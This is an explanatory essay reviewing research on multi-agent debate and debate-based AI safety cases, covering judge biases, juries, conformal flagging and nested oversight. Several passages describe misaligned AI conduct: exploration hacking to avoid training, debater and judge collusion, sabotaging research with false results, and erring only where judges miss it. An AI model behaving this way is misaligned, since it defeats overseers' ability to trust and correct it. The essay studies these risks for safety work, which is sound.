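A formula in the paper shows why removing repetition might help. If N estimates are equally reliable and each pair has a correlation of ρ, averaging them is only as good as averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent estimates. Five answers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more answers at that correlation can't raise this above 2. However, deleting repeated messages can only stop agents from treating the repetition as extra evidence; it doesn't make the remaining messages more independent.

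In one arithmetic problem, two agents first answered 117 and a third gave the right answer, 124. The group stayed with 117 in an ordinary discussion but settled on 124 with DAR. However, after reading the others' answers, one agent calculated 97 and still gave 124 as its final answer.

Across six sets of questions, four agents using DAR beat a vote among four answers with every model tested. But each agent answers at least twice, so a vote among eight answers is a fairer comparison:

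| Model | Vote, 4 answers | DAR, 4 agents | Vote, 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3% | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 68.5% | 71.1% | 71.9% |

The larger vote matched or beat DAR in all four cases, even without counting the compute used by the filter. Nguyen and colleagues also ran DAR for two rounds and reported whichever round did better. Their filter does seem to improve discussion, because DAR averaged higher than ordinary discussion with all four models. But if the only goal is accuracy for a given amount of compute, sampling more answers and voting works as well or better.

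### Starting with more answers and sharing confidence

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried to ensure that at least one agent starts with the right answer. They sampled ten answers from a model and kept the five that differed most from one another. At least one of the five was right 91% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 79% for five ordinary samples. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from 74% to 90%.

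Choosing for variety also discards information about how many samples agree. Suppose six of the ten samples give the right answer and the other four each give a different wrong one. A vote among all ten would pick the right answer, but the five most varied samples contain each answer only once, so the majority is lost.

They also trained the models to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to use one another's confidence when revising. Let w be the stated confidence, converted to a probability. The training reward was proportional to log w when the answer was right and to log(1 − w) when it was wrong. A model that states 90% loses about 0.1 if it is right and 2.3 if it is wrong, which discourages models from overstating their confidence. A further reward for correct answers taught the models to use what they read.

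In Choi and colleagues' model of discussion, beliefs stay the same on average because every answer counts equally. Zhu and colleagues proved that beliefs improve on average if more confident answers are more often right and count for more. In the earlier example, three participants each have three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. If right answers add two balls and wrong ones add one, each participant's average chance of being right rises from 60% to about 66% after one exchange.

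The improvements over a vote were modest. These are averages over the eight reported scores, two of which cover parts of a third:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Ordinary discussion | 69.1% | 66.5% |
| Varied first answers | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| Trained confidence | 74.2% | 70.3% |
| Both changes | 75.1% | 70.6% |

Models trained to combine answers, without a reward for accurate confidence, scored 73.1% and 69.3% when they also started with varied answers. Rewarding accurate confidence therefore seems to help beyond the effect of the extra training.

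The full method beat voting by about 2.5 points, but it used more computation. Its five agents each answered in five rounds, giving 25 answers, and it also needed five extra samples at the start, plus training. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare it with a vote among 25 or 30 answers. They found only a very weak correlation between the variety of first answers and the gain from discussion (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

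### Leaving the choice to a person

A group can also decline to choose when its members' probabilities suggest that it may be wrong. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe one way to do this, Conformal Social Choice, in *From Debate to Decision*. Three different models discuss a multiple-choice question for four rounds and give a probability for every option. The system averages these probabilities and keeps each option whose average is above a cut-off. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, it passes them to a person, and if none remain, the person reviews the whole question.

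The cut-off comes from questions with known answers. Suppose there are 99 of them and the aim is to keep the right answer 95% of the time. The system lists the average probability the group gave to the right answer on each question and sets the cut-off at the fifth-lowest. On a new question of the same kind, the right answer's probability is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The system would drop the right answer only if its probability were among the lowest five, so the chance of keeping it is at least 95%.

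This **coverage guarantee** holds even if the models' stated probabilities are badly wrong, but only if the new questions resemble the old ones, with no change in subject or difficulty. It is an average over all questions, so the system may be right less than 95% of the time when only one option remains. The guarantee also doesn't cover a system that checks after every round and acts as soon as one option is left, because such a system gets several chances to stop at a wrong answer.

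Wang and colleagues tested the method on 4,158 questions in eight subjects, each with ten options. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of these, and 24% of those disagreements ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. In total, the models agreed on a wrong answer for 586 questions, including those on which they agreed from the start. The method flagged 81.9% of these wrong agreements by keeping more than one option, but it also flagged 31.9% of the correct agreements.

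At these rates, the system would pass about 480 wrong agreements and 1,095 right ones to a person. About 4% of the agreements it didn't flag would be wrong, compared with 15% of all agreements. That is a large improvement, but it requires passing more than a third of the agreements to a person.

The results vary a great deal by subject:

| Subject | Cut-off after the last round | Options kept, on average | Wrong agreements flagged | Right agreements flagged |
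|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26% | 1.0 | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Physics | 2.7% | 1.3 | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Engineering | 0.5% | 3.8 | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Law | 0.3% | 6.9 | 97.5% | 95.9% |

In law, the models sometimes gave the right answer so little probability that the cut-off had to be extremely low. The system then flagged nearly everything, so a flag was little evidence that the answer was wrong. In mathematics, it missed 31 of the 35 cases where the models agreed on a wrong answer. This doesn't break the 95% guarantee, because the guarantee allows errors about 5% of the time, and the models agreed on a wrong answer only about that often.

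Simpler rules caught about as many mistakes. One rule flagged every question on which the top option's average probability was below 95%. It caught 79.4% of wrong agreements and flagged 26.8% of right ones. It missed about 15 more mistakes than the conformal method but spared a person about 175 unnecessary reviews, a trade many users would prefer. Two other rules, with cut-offs tuned on questions with known answers, caught about 80% of wrong agreements.

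The conformal method adds the guarantee and the list of options. A person who receives 560 and 595 can check those two answers, whereas one who receives only a warning has to start again. If the person can't tell which answer is right, one could hold a judged debate between the two. A list of seven legal answers out of ten is much less useful.

### When selection fails

A selector can choose the right answer only if one of the models proposed it. Suppose that on 90% of questions at least one model proposes the right answer, and that a majority vote is right on 70% of all questions. Even a perfect selector would fail on the remaining 10%. To beat the vote, a selector has to pick the right answer on more than 78% of the questions where it is available (70 ÷ 90).

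Discussion can sometimes fill this gap, as it did in Du and colleagues' arithmetic example. A group could save its first answers, discuss the question, and then select from all the answers that appeared. It would still need an option to reject every candidate. The conformal guarantee doesn't remove that need, since it applies to questions with a fixed list of options that includes the right one.

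A weak selector can lower a group's accuracy even if it picks out many correct minority answers. Suppose a majority vote is right on 80 of 100 questions, and on ten of the other 20 a minority has the right answer. If a judge selects the right answer on six of those ten but also overturns the majority on eight of the 80 questions where the majority was right, the group ends up with 78 right answers instead of 80.

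When the majority is right more often, a judge that selects an answer has more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Before replacing a vote with a judge, developers should therefore test the judge on questions like the ones the group will face, and count both the right answers it picks when the vote is wrong and the right answers it rejects when the vote is right.

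## What would have to be true for debate to support a safety claim?

A developer who wanted to rely on debate would have to show that the game rewards honest answers, that training has found the best way to play it, that the system stays honest in use, and that its remaining mistakes can't add up to serious harm. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, including Irving, worked through this argument for an AI system that does research inside an AI company in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). They don't think anyone can make the argument convincingly yet. The proofs about the game have improved since then. The biggest remaining problems are that human judges share some mistakes and that a model might avoid trying good strategies.

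A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases for AI alignment have drifted from the practice of safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while the AI versions tend to justify a finished system when it is deployed. This objection applies only partly to Buhl and colleagues. They sketched their safety case before such a system existed, to find out what evidence was missing, and under their plan training continues while people use the system.

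### The system in the sketch

The company runs two copies of the system. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. The other works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and does work that would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The danger is that this copy might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

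Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so a sincere mistake counts against the system as much as a lie. They try to limit how often the system is wrong, rather than prove that it has good intentions. They also assume that the system is only slightly more capable than people, and they leave out questions that involve value judgements.

### Does the game reward honesty?

Because people can't check the system's answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure called M. M would write out every possible argument and counterargument about a question and have a judge rule at the end of every branch. Running M would be impractical, but a debate between excellent players should reach the same result by following one branch. The developer then has to show that debate agrees with M and that M gives the right answers.

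Researchers have made real progress on agreement with M. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published soon afterwards, and Li and colleagues have since proved a stronger guarantee for the same class of stable arguments. But these proofs assume that human judgement is correct, so if people would answer the final question wrongly, even a perfect protocol will return that wrong answer.

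Whether M is right depends partly on whether step-by-step argument is a good way to find the truth. An experienced researcher may know that a project is unpromising without being able to argue the point step by step, and debate would miss such truths. Buhl and colleagues worry more about falsehoods that survive debate, such as those supported by arguments that use one term in two senses, as in the iceberg debate. A judge who sees only one subclaim wouldn't notice the switch, and prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, which might expose it.

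The arguments also have to be stable, meaning that small errors in their parts don't change the conclusion. In the sketch, the protocol gives no answer when an argument is unstable, which is safe but not useful. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence on how often research questions meet this condition.

### Mistakes that judges share

M also needs judges who get the final questions right. They can make random mistakes, because these cancel out over many debates, but averaging doesn't remove a bias they share. Suppose judges rate an answer out of 100, and each rating is the true value plus a shared bias of 3 points and a random error of typically 10 points. The random part of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, to about 1 point with 100 ratings and 0.1 with 10,000, while the bias stays at 3 points.

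If a judge always gets the same fifth of questions wrong, every training debate on those questions rewards a false answer, and further training makes the model more likely to give it.

Debaters can also exploit mistakes that people tend to share. Suppose people misjudge only 1% of simple claims, and an honest argument contains 100 simple claims. If the errors are random, there is a 63% chance that the argument contains at least one claim people misjudge (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A dishonest critic who can predict which claim people will get wrong can steer the debate there and win. A judge's average accuracy on simple claims is therefore a poor predictor of the judge's accuracy when an opponent chooses the claim.

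People share biases, and professional experience doesn't remove them. *Man and machine* (2026) lists experiments in which both jurors and professional judges made these errors. For example, their judgements shifted towards a number they had just heard, or they thought an event had been more predictable once they knew it had happened.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric that exploits cognitive biases can sway a debate. The researchers had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known culprits, with one model accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, by making them longer, adding jargon or logical fallacies, or trying to fix an early impression in the judge's mind. They did this to the honest side as often as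 to the dishonest one. Each of 369 people then judged one debate without having read the story.

The rewriting moved verdicts towards the side with the manipulated speeches by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The side that spoke first won 67% of the time when it had the manipulated speeches and 50% when its opponent had them, and the 8.6 points are half that difference. The estimates for the four kinds of rhetoric ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

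The title overstates what this experiment shows. When Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches, they left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never got to point out the fallacy or translate the jargon, and debate relies on such replies. The longer speeches also contained an extra reason, so part of their effect may have been legitimate. The researchers kept only debates in which the rewriting had swayed at least one of six AI judges and hadn't moved any of them the other way, so the sample favours cases where the rhetoric worked. On the other hand, nobody had trained these debaters to find people's weaknesses, and such training might produce stronger tricks.

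When asked afterwards, only 30% of judges correctly named the side that had used manipulative rhetoric. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them, but judges who had already rejected a side may also have been quicker to call it biased.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The same side opened every version of a story, and there were only four stories, so differences between the stories could explain part of this gap. Earlier work by Carro and colleagues found that an AI judge favoured the second speaker. Developers may therefore have to measure such biases separately for each kind of judge.

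### Better judges, juries and forbidden claims

Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. They suggest giving judges better tools, finding the right number and type of judges, and letting debaters block the kinds of claims that people tend to get wrong. Carro and colleagues report that Irving's August 2025 list of research areas for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project also included a suggestion to use several judges.

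Developers can already block some claims through the judge's instructions. In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge had to reject a solution that relied on an advanced outside result without proving it, partly because the model might cite results that don't exist. That rule is sensible when the judge can't look anything up. But the instructions also told the judge to ignore persuasive language, and the model still learned to fool it. Blocking a kind of claim also requires knowing that people are bad at judging it. And if debaters can block claims, a dishonest one could block a true claim that would expose a lie.

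Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) proposed diverse juries as another remedy. Their argument concerns recursive debates, in which the debaters keep narrowing the question. Carro and colleagues report that the three argue on theoretical grounds that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win these debates, and that diverse juries could reduce the risk.

The benefit of a larger jury depends on how many people an argument fools. If it fools 40% of potential jurors, it will fool a majority of a randomly chosen jury of nine 27% of the time, and a majority of a jury of 101 only 2% of the time. If it fools 60%, those figures rise to 73% and 98%. A larger jury therefore gives debaters a reason to look for tricks that work on most people, and it doesn't protect against those tricks.

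Adding copies of the same AI judge to a jury helps little, because the copies tend to make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between such copies' errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. On one benchmark, it was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax models. By the formula for correlated estimates, nine judges are equivalent to about 1.05 independent ones at a correlation of 0.95, and about 1.4 at 0.7. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent either. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best judge alone, because the strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes.

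Carro and colleagues tested AI juries whose members they had instructed to start with true or false beliefs. Increasing a jury from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to seven didn't significantly improve its majority vote. When seven copies discussed the debate, those in the minority gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6%. In mixed panels, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. This gives some support for diversity, as does the improvement from majority votes among people. But the debaters argued for fixed statements, so these experiments didn't test the worst case that Voudouris and colleagues consider crucial, in which a debater looks for a claim that would fool the whole panel.

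### Has training found the best strategies?

Even a game that rewards honesty won't produce an honest model unless training reaches an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by switching to any other strategy. A local equilibrium is not enough for the safety case, because it rules out only improvements from small changes in strategy.

Buhl and colleagues would begin with a proof that honest play is an equilibrium for some efficient players. The theory now provides this proof for stable arguments. They would then check that further training brings little extra reward, but rewards can also level off because a model is stuck or avoiding something. They support the claim that training can find the right equilibrium with a result about games small enough to list every strategy in a table, and they admit that this is weak evidence for language models. Attempts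 to train models as debaters have had mixed results so far, and they haven't come close to showing that any of them reached such an equilibrium.

The main danger they see is **exploration hacking**, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behavior that the model tries and gets rewarded for.

Collusion between debaters works the same way. Suppose Alice lies, and Bob sees the flaw but keeps quiet because both are copies of a model whose goals would be advanced if people believed the lie. The game is zero-sum, so Bob loses points by staying silent. If he exposes the lie even occasionally, he scores higher, and training makes him do it more often. Collusion can therefore last only if he almost never exposes it. If he speaks up once in 10,000 debates, a training run of 100,000 debates will include about ten examples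 to reinforce, but if he speaks up once in ten million, the chance of even one example is only about 1%.

An ordinary model that had never thought of the winning reply would produce the same silence. This is why Buhl and colleagues don't try to prove that a model has no hidden plan. They ask for **exploration guarantees**, meaning evidence that the model isn't missing out on large rewards from strategies it hasn't tried. A developer could look for such evidence in several ways:

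- Train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Sample many answers from a trusted model and see how much the best of them improve on its usual answers, as a lower limit on what exploration should achieve.
- Keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed, and see whether her reward falls.
- Examine the model's internal workings for signs that it has left good strategies untried.

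None of these methods yet gives a reliable guarantee, which Buhl and colleagues call a major gap. The test with a fixed Alice can fail if Bob is colluding with her, because more training may then leave her reward unchanged. Using a different model as Bob might help if it is good enough to find her mistakes. The experiment in which Kenton and colleagues told Alice to mislead doesn't settle the matter, because she had no reason to hide her abilities from training.

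The judge could also collude, because the model that imitates people's verdicts might deliberately misrepresent what they would say. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the judge can deceive in this way, but they leave open whether this would still work for a judge capable enough to do its job.

Better exploration helps only if the judge rewards the right things. A model that searches thoroughly for whatever wins will also find the judge's weak points, as the critics did when they learned to bully their judges. Better exploration could therefore make shared human errors more damaging unless developers reduce those errors too.

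### Does honesty last once people use the system?

A model may behave differently than it did in training because its tasks have changed or because it was only pretending to be honest. Buhl and colleagues would therefore never stop training it. Developers would use debate to examine every answer and action, and would regularly update the model using the same rewards as before.

This is meant for low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only limited damage. If c is the most damage one decision can do and k is the number of decisions between updates, then with a perfect training signal, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows roughly like ck√T over T decisions. With c = 1 and k = 10, the total is about 1,000 after 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision, and about 10,000 after a million decisions, or 0.01 per decision. The average keeps falling because the system learns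 from its mistakes.

The formula provides no assurance of safety if one early decision could be disastrous. It also assumes a perfect training signal, so it doesn't cover mistakes that debate fails to catch. If a new kind of task triggers a bias that judges share, training will reward the wrong behaviour however often the developers update the model.

The research paper that leaves the data centre gets a stricter check. Developers train a separate version of the model to assess it, hold several debates about whether it contains false claims, and use the paper only if it passes them all. If each debate had an independent 50% chance of catching a paper with false claims, five debates would miss it only 3% of the time. If each debate also had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound paper, five debates would reject 23% of sound papers. But adding debates doesn't help if judges always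 overlook the flaw.

A paper could also pass debates about whether each of its claims is true and still mislead by what it emphasises. Buhl and colleagues hope to catch some of this by debating the agent's actions while it prepares the paper, but they say other methods may be needed for choices that are harmful only in combination.

This part of the argument is logically straightforward, but the evidence for it would have to come from the real system. A developer would need to show that updates come often enough, reach every copy of the model and keep the error rate below the agreed limit. Debate experiments so far have mostly tested judges or trained models on fixed sets of questions, which is very different from supervising an agent whose work keeps changing.

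### How many mistakes can the setting tolerate?

Even if all this works and the system is wrong in at most 1% of its actions, whether it is safe depends on which actions those are. A dishonest system could behave well wherever debate would expose it and deliberately err only where judges would miss it. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume, as a worst case, that every remaining error is part of a single harmful plan.

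The developer then has to compare the number of errors with the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. If the agent takes 2,000 actions before a reset, a 1% error rate allows about 20 bad ones. That would be tolerable if serious sabotage took at least 50 coordinated actions, but not if it took five. This minimum is hard to estimate, because the developer has to work out the shortest harmful plan available to a system that may be cleverer than its developers.

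The closed data centre and regular resets are meant to ensure that it would take many errors to cause serious harm. They are weakest against the harm the sketch mainly addresses, because the model's research papers remain after a reset. A false result about how to make the next model safe could influence the company's work for months, and several such papers could support one another. The argument also fails in high-stakes settings, where one error may be enough. There, developers would need evidence that the model isn't faking its good behaviour, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be much harder to get.

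### What if the system is far more capable than its judges?

The sketch assumes a slightly superhuman system, so it doesn't show what would happen if the system far exceeded human ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Engels and colleagues, tries to model this. It treats oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system and gives each a score like the Elo ratings of chess players. The difference between two Elo ratings determines each player's chance of winning. Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9% of the time.

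A model's score in an oversight game rises with its general ability, but only within a range. Below that range the model is too weak to play properly, and above it extra ability no longer helps. Engels and colleagues checked this pattern on a modified version of Nim, a game of taking objects from piles, and then fitted it to four oversight games called Mafia, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames.

They also studied **nested oversight**, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Smaller steps are easier, but more steps create more chances to fail. To see the trade-off, suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer, and the rules of the game give each overseer an advantage worth 400 points:

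| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

A chain of four steps works best here, but it still fails two times out of three. These numbers are only an illustration, based on the assumptions that the steps succeed or fail independently and that one failure ruins the chain.

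The four games are also very different from real supervision. Each has rules and a definite winner, so researchers can tell when the overseer has lost, whereas someone supervising a research agent may never find out that their oversight failed. Predictions about much stronger systems depend on trends among existing models continuing. A safety case also needs an upper bound on the rate of harmful errors, which a win rate in a game doesn't provide.

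In the exchange that gustaf transcribed, Irving strongly disagreed with Yudkowsky's claim that current institutions can't align superhuman systems. Irving's paper with Buhl and colleagues gives some reasons for optimism about human judges. People probably have fewer moral and emotional biases about AI research than about many other subjects, and better tools, judge selection and protocols could reduce the remaining errors.

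These reasons are fair for a slightly superhuman research assistant, but they are less reassuring for a system that understands people's biases better than people do, because the remedies work best on biases that someone has already identified. Yudkowsky's claim about institutions also raises a problem that better protocols can't solve. A company would have to debate every action, retrain on schedule, keep the data centre closed, and hold the system back if the evidence was too weak, perhaps while competitors were moving ahead.

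In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, who helped propose debate in 2018, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Buhl and colleagues would combine debate with tests of the model's behaviour and studies of its internal workings. If three independent arguments each had a 50% chance of being sound, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one was sound. But if all three relied on people with the same blind spot, they could all fail together.
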